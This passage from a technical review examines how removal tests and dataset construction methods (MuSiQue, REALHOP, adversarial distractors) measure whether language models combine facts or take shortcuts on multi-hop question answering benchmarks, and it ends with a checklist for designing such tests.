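| Accuracy afterwards | 0.0% to 1.8% | 64.0% to 68.2% |
| Accuracy with the evidence | 19.6% to 44.7%, supporting documents only | 86.1% to 88.7%, full context |
| Questions | Two hops | Two to four hops |
| Models | Five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters | DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Max |
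| Instructions | Use only the documents, no outside sources | Answer from the passages, output only the answer |
| Way to decline | A field for marking the question unanswerable | None |
| Scoring | Exact match | A language model that accepts paraphrases |

The near-zero scores in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* do not confirm that the models rely on the documents and not on memorised knowledge, although the paper presents them that way. A model that knew every fact in MuSiQue would also score zero if it followed the instructions perfectly, because it would mark every question unanswerable.

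Most of the models also scored zero without documents on NeoQA, where there was nothing to remember because the facts don't exist outside the dataset. The test gives nearly the same result whether or not the models could have remembered the facts, so it can't show whether they knew the MuSiQue facts.

Tao and colleagues' instructions have the opposite effect. The grader marks a refusal as wrong, so a model that detects a gap can score only by filling it from memory or guessing.

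How much was removed also matters, and the renaming experiment allows a rough estimate of its effect. With new names, 42% of answers survived a removal, presumably through cues and guesses. With the original names, 77% survived. If memory accounts for the whole difference, and works independently of the cues, the models could supply a missing fact with probability p, where

0.77 = 1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − p),

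which gives p ≈ 0.6. They would then know both facts of a two-hop question about 36% of the time. On questions that Tao and colleagues' models can answer with the full context, taking away all the documents instead of one paragraph should therefore reduce accuracy from about 77% to about 36%. That is a large part of the gap. The true figure could be lower, since splitting the facts probably contributed to the difference and p would then be less than 0.6. It could also be higher if the models remember some answers directly.

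The remaining gap, from about 36% to under 2%, must come from the models, the scoring and the instructions. Small models know fewer facts, and the ones in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* answered fewer than half of the two-hop questions correctly even when given only the two supporting documents. Exact match also rejects right answers in the wrong form. According to the paper, more lenient scoring would have raised accuracy on MuSiQue by roughly 8 to 15 points in the experiments with documents. These differences could explain much of the gap but seem unlikely to bring accuracy down to zero, so the invitation to decline probably explains the rest.

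Neither paper separates these causes, because neither includes the other's test. Running Tao and colleagues' three models without documents, once with each set of instructions, would show how much the instructions matter. If the models answered about a third of the two-hop questions when required to answer, and almost none when allowed to decline, the two papers' results would no longer conflict.

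## When does removing facts give the wrong verdict?

A removal test can give the wrong verdict for reasons other than memory. The removed fact may appear elsewhere in the context, the deletion may confuse the model, or the model may guess correctly. Depending on the problem, joint reasoning can look like a shortcut, or vice versa.

### Evidence left behind

BNR, the DiRe probe and sufficiency tests underestimate joint reasoning when a distractor repeats the deleted fact, because a model can still combine the facts and answer. Under BNR and the DiRe probe, that answer counts as evidence that the model skipped a hop. In a sufficiency test, the model loses all credit for the question because it correctly reports that the context is sufficient.

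Trivedi and colleagues found two substitutes among 115 HotpotQA distractors. One belongs to a question about which genre Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie both sing, to which the answer is country. The supporting paragraph on Diffie calls him a country singer, but a distractor about a song he co-wrote, "My Give a Damn's Busted", also calls him a country artist. The question also implies that both men sing the same genre, so the paragraph on Drake is enough to answer it. If a model still answers "country" without the Diffie paragraph, it may have used the substitute or relied on the Drake paragraph alone.

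Every HotpotQA question has eight distractors. If each one has an independent 1.7% chance (2 in 115) of being a substitute, then 1 − 0.983^8 = 12.8% of questions, or about one in eight, would have at least one substitute.

Trivedi and colleagues used this rate to estimate how much a person who made no mistakes would lose on the sufficiency groups. They assumed a strict score that requires the person to pick exactly the marked supporting facts. If a context has k substitutes for a fact, the person has k + 1 equally good paragraphs to choose from and picks the marked one with probability 1/(k + 1). On the original question, she earns the point only if she does. On the sufficiency group, she never earns it, because she will call a context sufficient that the dataset labels insufficient. Her expected loss is therefore 1/(k + 1) for each question with substitutes:

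| Substitutes in the context | Share of questions | Loss per question | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.18% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.06% | 1/2 | 6.03 |
| 2 | 0.73% | 1/3 | 0.24 |
| 3 or more | 0.03% | 1/4 or less | 0.01 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.28 |

The loss would be about twice as large if the score counted only the answer. The person would get the original question right whichever paragraph she used, so she would lose the full point on each of the 12.8% of questions that have a substitute.

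The bigger problem is the size of the sample. With 2 substitutes in 115 distractors, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.2% to 6.1%:

| True rate per distractor | Questions with a substitute | Loss on the strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.7% | 0.8 points |
| 1.7% | 12.8% | 6.3 points |
| 6.1% | 40% | 18 points |

XLNet's exact-match scores fell by about 18 points on these groups. Wrong labels probably account for much less than that, but the sample is too small to rule out that they explain the whole drop. The calculation also assumes that substitutes are spread evenly over questions. If substitutes cluster around famous people, fewer questions are affected.

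MuSiQue-Full reduces the problem by excluding every paragraph that contains the intermediate answer. But matching names can miss a paraphrase. For example, a paragraph saying that Pohamba took over from Namibia's founding president answers the question about Namibia without naming Sam Nujoma. Trivedi and colleagues checked 50 labels by hand, and 45 matched. This gives a confidence interval of 78% to 97% for the labels' accuracy, though some of the five mismatches may have been the checker's own mistakes.

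Searching more widely for text to delete also means removing more of it, which makes it more likely that a model fails because it lost something other than the fact under test. In their FRAMES audit, Tao and colleagues deleted the sentence stating a hop, then deleted any other text they found in which both ends of the hop appeared together. They warn that this can remove harmless text and still leave another route to the answer.

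### Inputs unlike the training data

A trained model may also fail because a context with a gap is unlike anything it has seen. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in image recognition by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in every image with an average colour. The accuracy of a model trained on ordinary images fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.5%. The damaged images evidently still contained most of the information needed, and the first model failed largely because it had never learned to ignore the replaced pixels.

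The same thing happens with text, though usually on a smaller scale. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed the same random words from sentences in five different ways, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the removal method. On movie reviews, cutting the words out of the text lowered one model's accuracy by up to 4.7 points more than leaving them in place and making the model ignore them.

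Hase and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of complete and partial inputs. This raised accuracy on partial inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on complete ones by only 0.7. The models also seemed to depend less on particular words. On a set of yes/no questions about passages, removing the most important words lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points, but lowered the confidence of a model trained on the mixture by only 32.

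The extra training kept the original label on inputs that had lost up to 95% of their words, which may have taught the models to answer from less evidence. Unfamiliar input may therefore not explain the full 24 points by which the first figure was higher. Inoculation, the small amount of extra training used with the DiRe probe, carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

Unfamiliar input can also make a model seem to depend less on the evidence than it does. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a question for as long as the model kept its answer. One question asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on. With only the word "did" left, the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91. People's F1 scores fell from 81 to 32 on questions shortened this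 way.

The model had a default answer for that passage, and its training had not taught it to be less confident when the question made no sense. Keeping the same answer after "Tesla" and "Astor" were removed therefore doesn't show that the model ignores those words when they are present. Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that left the answer unchanged, so their examples are more extreme than a test with fixed deletions would produce. But the DiRe probe chooses between two answers by their confidence, which is unreliable on inputs like these.

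Current language models have seen far more varied text, but damaged input still shifts their answers. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all the nouns from a natural language inference dataset. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the same answer to 87% of the examples, up from 52% with the nouns present. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. To correct for the bias towards one answer, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score over all the examples before picking the highest. The figure rose to 49%, so the bias had hidden more than half of the model's remaining above-chance performance.

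Removing whole paragraphs from a list disrupts the input much less than removing every noun, because the remaining text is still ordinary. In Tao and colleagues' control deletions on MuSiQue, models lost only about 3% of their right answers. If deletions shift a model towards one answer, that could still matter for sufficiency labels and yes/no questions, where the shift can be mistaken for a judgment about the evidence.

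### Length, position and broken references

Training a model on partial contexts makes such contexts familiar to it, but also lets it learn from traces of the deletion. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a model retrained on damaged images can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. In a sufficiency test, a context that is shorter than usual, or always has its gap in the same place, could also reveal the label.

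A marker such as "[text removed]" would be an even stronger cue. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing from the copy. Marking the omissions improved their performance by 35.7% on average. A sufficiency test with markers would therefore be easier, and a model could pass it by spotting the marker.

The shape of a deletion can matter as well as its size. Hooker and colleagues used their retraining method to compare techniques for finding the most important pixels in an image, reasoning that removing important pixels should hurt a retrained model most. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that they could often improve a technique's result by processing its output in ways that added no information about the model. They traced this to a bias in favour of blurry regions. Tao and colleagues'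 detailed MuSiQue control has a related gap because it matches the amount of deleted text but not its shape.

Matching lengths exactly seems to matter less, at least for large effects. Tao and colleagues rebuilt a version of FRAMES with invented names. When the two lengths were within 25% of each other, models scored 62 to 77 points higher after a control deletion than after losing a hop. The difference was still 61 to 70 points for pairs within 5%, although only 30 questions per model remained.

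Deleting a sentence from continuous text can change the meaning of what remains. In the invented passage "Ruth Penn designed the Weir Bridge. Ada Holm designed the Tarn Bridge. She was born in Ashby," deleting the middle sentence makes "she" refer to Ruth Penn and gives her a false birthplace. Trivedi and colleagues designed the DiRe probe for paragraphs in no particular order, where this rarely happens. For ordered text, they suggest carefully replacing a fact instead of deleting it. Replacements need checking too, since new sentences can also have unclear pronouns. Human reviewers checked 100 of the MuSiQue questions that Tao and colleagues had rebuilt by inserting sentences, and found two in which a pronoun referred to the wrong person or thing.

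### Abstaining and guessing

A model can lose the right answer without ever having joined the facts. A one-paragraph reader already has a BNR of 50% on two-hop questions, and one that abstains readily looks better still. Suppose a reader always takes the shortcut, but cautious instructions make it decline on a share *a* of partial contexts, whatever is missing. It still fails whenever the answer paragraph is gone, and now also fails on a share *a* of the contexts without the linking paragraph. Its BNR is

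(1 + a) / 2,

which is 50% if it never declines, 75% if it declines half the time and 100% if it always does. The reader never joins two facts in any of these cases.

Counting abstentions after a control deletion helps to expose mere caution, because a reader that is only being cautious should decline about as often when the missing text is irrelevant. *Load-Bearing Context* reports such a comparison on linguistic puzzles, in which the researchers deleted either a random example or one that a question depended on. Claude abstained 30 times after deletions, but 9 of those were on puzzles that it had declined to answer before anything was deleted. Of the other 21, 10 followed a random deletion and 11 a targeted one. Claude's abstentions therefore give very little evidence about whether it noticed the loss of the important example. Gemini had only two new abstentions, both after targeted deletions,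 which is too few to support a conclusion.

Guessing lowers BNR instead. Suppose a removal takes away something the model needs in a share *n* of cases, and the model then guesses right with probability *g*. It loses the answer only when the guess fails, so

BNR = n × (1 − g).

| Answer format | Chance of a right guess, g | BNR if the model needs every fact | BNR if it needs half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
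| Open answer that is hard to guess | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Four options | 25% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Yes or no | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A BNR of 50% therefore means something different for yes/no questions than for open ones, and a combined score hides the difference. About a fifth of HotpotQA's questions are comparisons, most with two possible answers, so a model that needed every fact and guessed when one was missing would score about 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. Current models score only 16.6%, which guessing between two answers cannot explain.

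The formula assumes that the model reasoned its way to every right answer it gave with the full context, but some of those answers may also be guesses. For example, a model might reason correctly through 60 of 100 yes/no questions and guess the other 40, getting 20 of them right. BNR is calculated over all 80 right answers. After a removal, the model has to guess on the 60 questions it had reasoned through, and it gets half of them right. If it repeats its earlier guesses on the other 20, those stay right. It therefore loses 30 of 80 answers, for a BNR of 37.5%, even though it needed both facts every time it reasoned.

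Models also don't guess evenly between "yes" and "no". If a model says "no" whenever it lacks evidence, removing the facts will leave all its correct "no" answers unchanged and make all its correct "yes" answers wrong. Its overall BNR depends mostly on how many of the answers are "no", so researchers should report BNR separately for "yes" and "no" questions.

### Noise and selection

BNR starts from right answers that usually come from a single run. Some of them were lucky, and the model may get those questions wrong the next time even with no facts removed.

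Suppose a model always answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and has a 60% chance on each of the other 50. In the first run, it gets 50 + 30 = 80 right. If the researcher runs the model again on the same contexts, it gets the same 50 right but only 18 (60%) of the 30. It has lost 12 of its 80 right answers, so its "BNR" is 15% even though the researcher deleted nothing.

Overall accuracy wouldn't show this. In the second run, the model correctly answers 12 of the 20 questions it first got wrong, so its accuracy is still 80%. Accuracy can therefore stay the same after a control deletion even when there is a lot of noise, so the researcher needs to know how many of the originally right answers stayed right. Tao and colleagues reported that number for MuSiQue but gave only overall accuracy for HotpotQA, where BNR was so low that even a few points of noise would be a noticeable part of it.

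Choosing questions by their earlier results makes the problem worse. In *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026) picked 64 cases from a dataset of questions about tables and linked Wikipedia passages. They picked cases that a model had earlier answered correctly with a particular passage and incorrectly without it, so the difference in accuracy was 100 points by design. When they ran the cases again, three times with the passage and three times without, the difference was 77.6 points. Part of the decrease presumably comes from lucky and unlucky answers in the earlier runs, though the earlier contexts also differed in other ways. Removing another passage of similar length had no clear effect, so the selected passage did matter for these cases. But the 77.6 points are not an estimate of how much it would matter for questions chosen at random.

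Selection also complicates comparisons between datasets. A model answers fewer questions correctly on a harder dataset, and those questions may differ in kind from the ones it answers correctly on an easier dataset. To check this, Tao and colleagues compared the original and rebuilt versions of MuSiQue questions using only those that each model got right in both forms (482 to 599 questions, depending on the model). This restriction changed the difference in BNR between the two versions by about one point, so selection had little effect on this comparison.

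On about 80 FRAMES questions, each model's BNR varied by around two points across three runs. Even when such an average is steady, the verdict on a single question can change from run to run. An average can also hide a real effect if it includes questions the deletion could not affect. *Load-Bearing Context* found only a modest fall in overall accuracy, partly because each deleted example mattered to only a few of a puzzle's questions.

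### Defective questions and answer keys

Before testing parts of their construction method, Tao and colleagues drew 80 questions from MuSiQue and looked closely at those that at most two of nine models had answered correctly. They removed seven:

| Question, in short | Marked answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the child of Mahmoud Mirza's father? | Ahmad Shah Qajar | Mirza is also a child of that father, and all nine models named him |
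| Which team does the BBC's 2017 African footballer of the year play for? | Egypt's national team | Models named his club, which is also right |
| Which mountain can you see from Portland? | Tualatin Mountains | Several mountains are visible |
| Which county borders Bancroft's county? | Haliburton County | It has several neighbours, and naming a second one makes the answer count as wrong |
| When did Nissan and two other carmakers open US plants? | 1981 | Models answered "early 1980s" |
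| When did Toyota's luxury division change the RX 350's body style? | A sentence saying that sales began in April 2012 | Models answered "March 2012" |
| How were certain people expelled from a natural boundary of Thailand? | The dynasty regrouped and defeated the Portuguese | The four hops don't form a question that makes sense |

Seven in 80 is about 9%. The true share of flawed questions may be higher, because checking only the questions that most models got wrong misses those where the models' answers match a flawed answer key.

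Most of these defects lower a model's accuracy more than they affect its BNR, because a question marked "wrong" with the full context is excluded from the BNR calculation. They distort BNR when the model answers correctly both times but words its answers differently. For example, a model might name only Haliburton County with the full context, then add a second neighbouring county after a removal. The grader would record a lost answer, although the second answer still included the marked county.

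Partly correct answers have a similar effect. In the FRAMES audit, the grader could give half marks, but BNR counted them as failures. If a removal changed the answer from a full date to just the year, BNR would rise. A control deletion on the same questions can show how often wording and grading alone produce such changes.

### A checklist for designing a test

1. Have people answer a sample of the questions with the full context, and repair or drop questions with ambiguous wording or incomplete keys. Include questions that models get right.
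2. Search the whole context for other statements of each fact, including ones that use a different name. For a sample of questions, have people read every remaining paragraph, not just one distractor. Finding 9 substitutes in 500 distractors instead of 2 in 115 would narrow the estimate of the human loss from 1–18 points to roughly 3–12.
3. Remove whole paragraphs if their order doesn't matter. In continuous text, replace the fact with unrelated material of similar length, then reread the passage for broken references. Don't leave a visible marker where the text was.
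4. Run a control deletion that matches the length, position and shape of the real one.
5. Remove every fact in turn and report the results separately for linking facts and answer facts. Check what the model already knows as well, so that memory doesn't pass for a shortcut.
6. Use answers that are hard to guess. If yes/no questions are unavoidable, report "yes" and "no" separately and compare each with chance.
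7. Run the test once with an answer required and once with permission to decline. Count abstentions with the full context and after control deletions, as well as after real ones.
8. Repeat each condition at least three times, including the unchanged full context, to see how many right answers the model loses by chance.
9. Measure control losses on the same questions as BNR. When comparing two datasets built from the same questions, also report the result for questions that the model gets right in both.
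10. Publish full-context accuracy and the number of questions alongside BNR. Calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, because several removals from one question are not independent tests.

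## Can questions be built so that every fact is needed?

An obvious way to fix the bonobo question is to add paragraphs about other animals with former names. Fixing thousands of questions this way requires an automatic method, and the first such methods only partly worked.

### Harder distractors

Min and colleagues used their own one-paragraph model to choose new distractors. For each HotpotQA question, they searched Wikipedia for 50 opening paragraphs, ran single-paragraph BERT on each, and kept the eight that the model rated most likely to contain the answer. Only about 10% of these overlapped with the original distractors. In a stricter version, they first limited the 50 candidates to paragraphs about the same type of thing as the supporting paragraphs, such as a person. The table shows the model's answer F1:

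| Distractors in the test | Trained on original distractors | Trained on misleading distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| Misleading | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| Misleading, same type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The misleading distractors lowered the model's score by 20 points, but retraining the model on them recovered 13 of those points. The retrained model still read one paragraph at a time, so it can't have learned to combine facts from different paragraphs. It probably learned different cues, which would also explain why it scored eight points lower than before on the original distractors. A model's score on new distractors may therefore be a poor measure of how hard they are to get around unless the model has been trained on them.

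Jiang and Bansal wrote distractors instead of searching for them. They had found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions, usually because only one paragraph matched the last part of the question. In one example, a system has to find the city where the singer Sachin Warrier's former employer has its headquarters. The employer is Tata Consultancy Services and the answer is Mumbai, but no distractor mentions a headquarters, so a system can find the answer without identifying the employer.

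Their program copies the company's paragraph and changes "Mumbai" to a similar word, "Delhi". To keep the copy from contradicting the original, the program also replaces the company's name with a random article title. The result describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, based in Delhi. A system that looks only for a headquarters now finds two cities. A system could recognize the fake paragraphs if their titles never appeared on real ones, so the program also adds a real paragraph with the same title.

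Jiang and Bansal tested a baseline and a two-step model that can focus on a different part of the question at each step. They trained a version of each that also had to mark the supporting sentences. These are the exact-match scores, with four fake paragraphs for each supporting paragraph that contained the answer:

| Model | Ordinary training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, fakes in test | Fakes in training and test |
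|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.32 | 26.67 | 37.65 |
| Baseline, marks sentences | 43.12 | 34.00 | 44.65 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 40.72 |
| Two-step, marks sentences | 46.41 | 32.30 | 46.87 |

The two-step model beat the baseline by eight points on the fakes, but it was already five points ahead on the ordinary test. When both models also had to mark sentences, the two-step model did slightly worse than the baseline on the fakes. The two-step design therefore doesn't seem to have helped much with the fakes.

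After training on fakes, the models that marked sentences did as well with fakes present as they had on the ordinary test. They may have learned to follow the chain from Warrier to the company, but they may also have learned to recognise fakes, because a technology company named after a racing circuit is odd. Many shortcuts probably remained, since XLNet's DiRe score in Trivedi and colleagues' comparison was still 47 F1 with the fakes, against 36 on the sufficiency groups.

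Each fake competes with only the last hop of a question. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Bhuiya and colleagues, instead adds a complete false chain, with a paragraph for every hop and a wrong answer at the end. In Tao and colleagues' audit, models had a BNR of 48.9% on these questions and 16.6% on ordinary HotpotQA. With the full context, models were slightly more accurate on the questions with false chains than on ordinary HotpotQA, although the two samples contained different questions. False chains seem to make current models depend more on the evidence without making the questions much harder for them.

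Some of that increase could come from the false chain, which stays in the context after a real fact is removed. It is then the only complete chain, and it leads to a wrong answer. A model that remembers the right answer might still give the wrong one because the text supports it better, and BNR would count this as needing the missing fact.

### Testing each link before writing the question

For MuSiQue, Trivedi and colleagues began with single-hop questions from five existing datasets and looked for pairs they could join. Two questions fit together if the answer to the first is a named entity that appears in the second. Pairs can also link up into longer questions. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" combines three:

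1. At what location did Billy Giles die? (Belfast)
2. What part of the UK is Belfast located in? (Northern Ireland)
3. What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland? (pound sterling)

The chain is useful only if a reader needs each answer to find the next. To check this, Trivedi and colleagues masked the earlier answer in the later question and gave the result to a trained model. If the model could still answer, they rejected the pair. Formally, the finished question should meet two conditions for a strong model M and context C:

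for every link from qⱼ to qᵢ: M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ

for every single-hop question qᵢ: M(qᵢ; no context) ≠ aᵢ

Here aⱼ and aᵢ are the answers to qⱼ and qᵢ. The first condition requires every link to matter, and the second requires the model to need the text. For the question about Billy Giles, they amount to these tests:

| What the model gets | Question fails if the model answers |
|---|---|
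| "What part of the UK is ___ located in?" and the context | Northern Ireland |
| "What is the unit of currency in ___?" and the context | Pound sterling |
| Any of the three complete questions, without the context | That question's answer |

If the context mentioned only one currency, a model could ignore the blank and answer with that currency, just as a reader can pick the only renamed animal in the bonobo context.

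Trivedi and colleagues tested pairs of questions before building longer chains. They gave each masked question to two models, along with the right paragraph and nine distractors. They kept the question if the models' average answer F1 was at most 0.25, or if it was at most 0.75 and the models didn't always identify the supporting paragraph correctly. The filter therefore let through some questions that the models answered partly correctly. It kept 26.5% of the second questions in pairs, which can become either middle or final hops in longer chains. The test without context applied only to the first question in each pair, and 74.5% of those passed.

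Crowd workers then turned the surviving chains into natural questions. Trivedi and colleagues also took two other precautions. They kept the single-hop questions, answers and supporting paragraphs used in training out of the test questions, and they drew distractors from paragraphs that answer other single-hop questions. To measure the effect of each step, they rebuilt the dataset without it and trained the same kinds of models again:

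| Version of MuSiQue | One paragraph, answer F1 | All paragraphs, answer F1 | One-paragraph score as share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 32.0 | 42.3 | 76% |
| No masking filter | 59.2 | 60.6 | 98% |
| Random division into training and test | 85.1 | 87.3 | 97% |
| Distractors from all of Wikipedia | 41.7 | 50.3 | 83% |
| Ten paragraphs instead of 20 | 28.0 | 54.1 | 52% |

Without the masking filter, a model that read all the paragraphs together did hardly better than one that read a single paragraph. The comparison isn't perfect, because a language model wrote the unfiltered questions, while crowd workers wrote the filtered ones. But awkward wording alone seems unlikely to explain the one-paragraph model's 27-point gain.

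Up to 100 multi-hop questions can share a single-hop question, so the random division put many of the same hops in both training and test. This let models reuse what they had learned about individual hops. A model that saw the context but not the question scored 69.5.

The last row doesn't fit Trivedi and colleagues' conclusion that a longer context makes MuSiQue less open to shortcuts. Adding distractors to go from 10 paragraphs to 20 raised the one-paragraph model's score by 4 points, but it lowered the score by 12 points for the model that reads every paragraph and so could join the facts.

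### How much of MuSiQue still allows shortcuts?

A probe model trained to do as well as possible without joining facts had a DiRe score of 37.8 answer F1 on MuSiQue, 63.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 68.8 on HotpotQA. MuSiQue is also harder, so these scores should be compared with those of a model that can select several paragraphs and read them together. Disconnected reasoning could reach 92% of that model's score on HotpotQA and 80% on each of the other two datasets. By this relative measure, MuSiQue was no better than 2WikiMultihopQA, though its longer questions give the probe more chances to succeed by luck.

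The better hop-by-hop model scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop ones and 28.1 on four-hop ones, a decline that would be expected if every hop adds another chance of error. The model that reads all the paragraphs at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops, which is more consistent with it skipping some hops.

Trivedi and colleagues also repeated the masking test on finished validation questions, using models trained on the final dataset. This time 79.0% of the second questions passed, up from 26.5%, but about a fifth still failed.

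The wording of the finished question may create further shortcuts that the filter can't detect. For the question about Namibia, the filter tests "Who succeeded ___?", which gives a model almost no words to match with a paragraph. The finished question is "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" A paragraph about Nujoma's successor would probably contain "President" and "Namibia", so a model might find it without identifying Nujoma. Testing the finished question with the first paragraph removed would show whether this happens.

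Whether a question meets the conditions also depends on the model used to check it. A trained reading model from 2021 might need a paragraph to find Northern Ireland's currency, but a current language model can name it from memory. Such questions no longer meet the second condition, which helps explain why current models have a BNR of only 27.4% on MuSiQue.

### Rebuilding the facts

REALHOP, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, rewrites the evidence so that models can't rely on memory. Their illustration is a question that asks, in effect, which museum displays a manuscript by a certain man's son. In the original, the man is Alan Reed, the manuscript is *River Notes* and the answer is the North Museum. Language models plan and write the changes, in three steps:

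1. **New names.** Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters* and the answer becomes the Harbor Museum. The relations between them stay the same.
2. **Split facts.** For at least half of the hops, including the last, two or more statements replace a single fact. One sentence lists *Winter Letters* as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another says that entry E7 is on display at the Harbor Museum. Neither is enough alone.
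3. **Competing paths.** Evan's nephew wrote another manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, and the West Museum displays it. A reader who looks only for a museum with a manuscript now has two answers to choose from.

The new sentences go into existing passages, whose original text stays as background. Programs check that every planned fact is present, and language models check for ambiguous names and unintended correct answers. Every hop must keep at least one complete competing path. Tao and colleagues finalized the dataset before running any removal tests, so they didn't raise BNR by discarding questions that models could answer with a fact missing.

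On 790 MuSiQue questions, average BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with the full context fell from about 87% to between 68.5% and 83.5%, depending on the model. After control deletions, models lost 7% to 10% of their right answers, up from about 3%. But they lost about 94% when a supporting paragraph was removed, so general sensitivity to deletion can explain only a small part of the increase in BNR.

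A model that used only the answer paragraph would have a BNR of about 41% on questions of these lengths. If each of the models' right answers either came from that paragraph alone or needed every fact, a BNR of 94.4% would mean that about one in ten came from the paragraph alone.

The competing paths also help distinguish systems that join facts from those that check for each fact separately, which removals can't do. A system that checks separately loses its answer whenever a fact is removed, just as a joint reasoner does. In the museum example, it would find both manuscripts and both museums but have no reason to choose Harbor over West, so it would guess correctly half the time. Accuracy of 68.5% to 83.5% with the full context is therefore some evidence that the models join facts, provided no other cue reveals the right path.

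When the models got a question wrong with the full context, they gave the exact answer at the end of a competing path 64% to 70% of the time. Many of these errors therefore came from following the wrong relation, such as nephew instead of son.

### Which change matters most?

Tao and colleagues built several versions of 73 MuSiQue questions to separate the effects. They used two kinds of competing path. A strict path breaks the question's requirements only at the hop under test. For example, Evan's son might have translated a second manuscript instead of writing it. A flexible path can also break them at a later hop, for example by having a museum store the manuscript instead of displaying it. The current models are the three from the audit, and the older ones include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1:

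| Version | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, current models | BNR, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| Rewritten evidence only | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| Rewritten, with flexible paths | 34.2% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| Rewritten, with strict paths | 25.3% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Rewritten, with both | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

Adding either kind of competing path raised the BNR of the rewritten questions by nearly 30 points, and adding both raised it only slightly more. The competing paths made current models more dependent on the evidence, but they also made the questions far too hard for older models, which lost most of their accuracy.

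Rewriting uses new names, splits facts, and puts the answer only in the inserted text, whereas the background might have repeated the original answer. No version changes only the names, so the 35-point rise from rewriting can't show how much of the models' success on the original questions came from memory. The experiment also didn't add these competing paths to the original questions, where they might have helped less because a model that remembers the answer can ignore them.

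The method also raised BNR on the selected FRAMES questions, from 6.6–8.1% to 88.9–89.9%. Tao and colleagues then inserted invented chains into 216 long documents from LongBench v2, the longest about 575,000 tokens. BNR was between 96.5% and 98.1%, but the three models they audited had answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly with the full context, so each of these BNR figures comes from fewer than 90 questions.

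Deleting a random fifth of these documents lowered accuracy by 11 to 24 points, compared with about 2 points for the original questions. The new questions also separated models more clearly. When 16 models were tested on multiple-choice versions of both sets, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 59.2 points on the new questions and 13.9 on the old. Claude Opus 5 scored highest on the new set, with 94.4%.

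Tao and colleagues acknowledge that these questions are artificial. Few real documents state where a manuscript is on display by giving a catalogue number in one place and explaining it in another. Ordinary text also repeats facts and gives readers other clues, which are often sensible to use. The results are good evidence that current models can depend on every fact when the text provides no other way to reach the answer, but they don't show how often models do so on ordinary text.

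Tao and colleagues also tested existing models, but they did not train a one-paragraph reader on the rebuilt questions, which is the check that exposed the weakness of Min and colleagues' distractors. A trained reader might find patterns here too. For instance, the method puts the true facts into the passages that held the original evidence, while competing facts can go elsewhere.

### Training models not to take shortcuts

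Researchers have also tried to change the models, for example by altering the evidence during training and using the effect on the answer to teach the model which evidence matters. Guo and colleagues report that a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues, which selects supporting sentences by their causal effect on the predicted answer, reduced disconnected reasoning but also lowered the score on the original questions.

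Guo and colleagues tried to avoid that loss. Their method takes each paragraph s in turn and treats the remaining paragraphs as c. A model could reach the answer from s alone, from c alone or from the two together, and only the last counts as joint reasoning. In training, the model F therefore makes three predictions for a question q, which the method adds up:

training prediction = F(q, s, c\*) + F(q, s\*, c) + F(q, s, c) − C

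In the first term, paragraphs from other questions (c\*) replace the rest of the context, so the model can use only s. In the second, s\* is a damaged copy of s. C is a learned constant that stands for what the model would guess without evidence. The first two terms are meant to account for answers the model can get by a shortcut, so that the third captures what requires both s and c. When answering new questions, the model uses only F(q, s, c) − C.

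The damaged copy is a weak point because the method selects 15% of the words in s and leaves a tenth of those unchanged, so about 86% of the paragraph survives. The second term can still depend on much of the evidence it is meant to exclude.

The table shows answer F1 with the full context and what remains after subtracting the DiRe score. DFGN and HGN are systems that connect pieces of the text in a graph.

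| Model | HotpotQA score | HotpotQA remainder | 2WikiMultihopQA score | 2WikiMultihopQA remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 → 74.0 | 26.7 → 28.5 | 59.7 → 58.9 | 48.1 → 49.1 |
| XLNet | 76.2 → 75.9 | 25.9 → 26.1 | not tested | not tested |
| DFGN | 71.7 → 73.3 | 27.2 → 25.0 | 55.6 → 49.6 | 46.3 → 41.6 |
| HGN | 73.3 → 70.9 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 60.3 → 57.7 | 48.7 → 48.0 |

The gains for answers are small and inconsistent. The method raised the remainder for three of the four models on HotpotQA but for only one of three on 2WikiMultihopQA, where DFGN's full-context score fell by six points and its DiRe score by only 1.3. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method carries over to 2WikiMultihopQA, but these results give little support for that.

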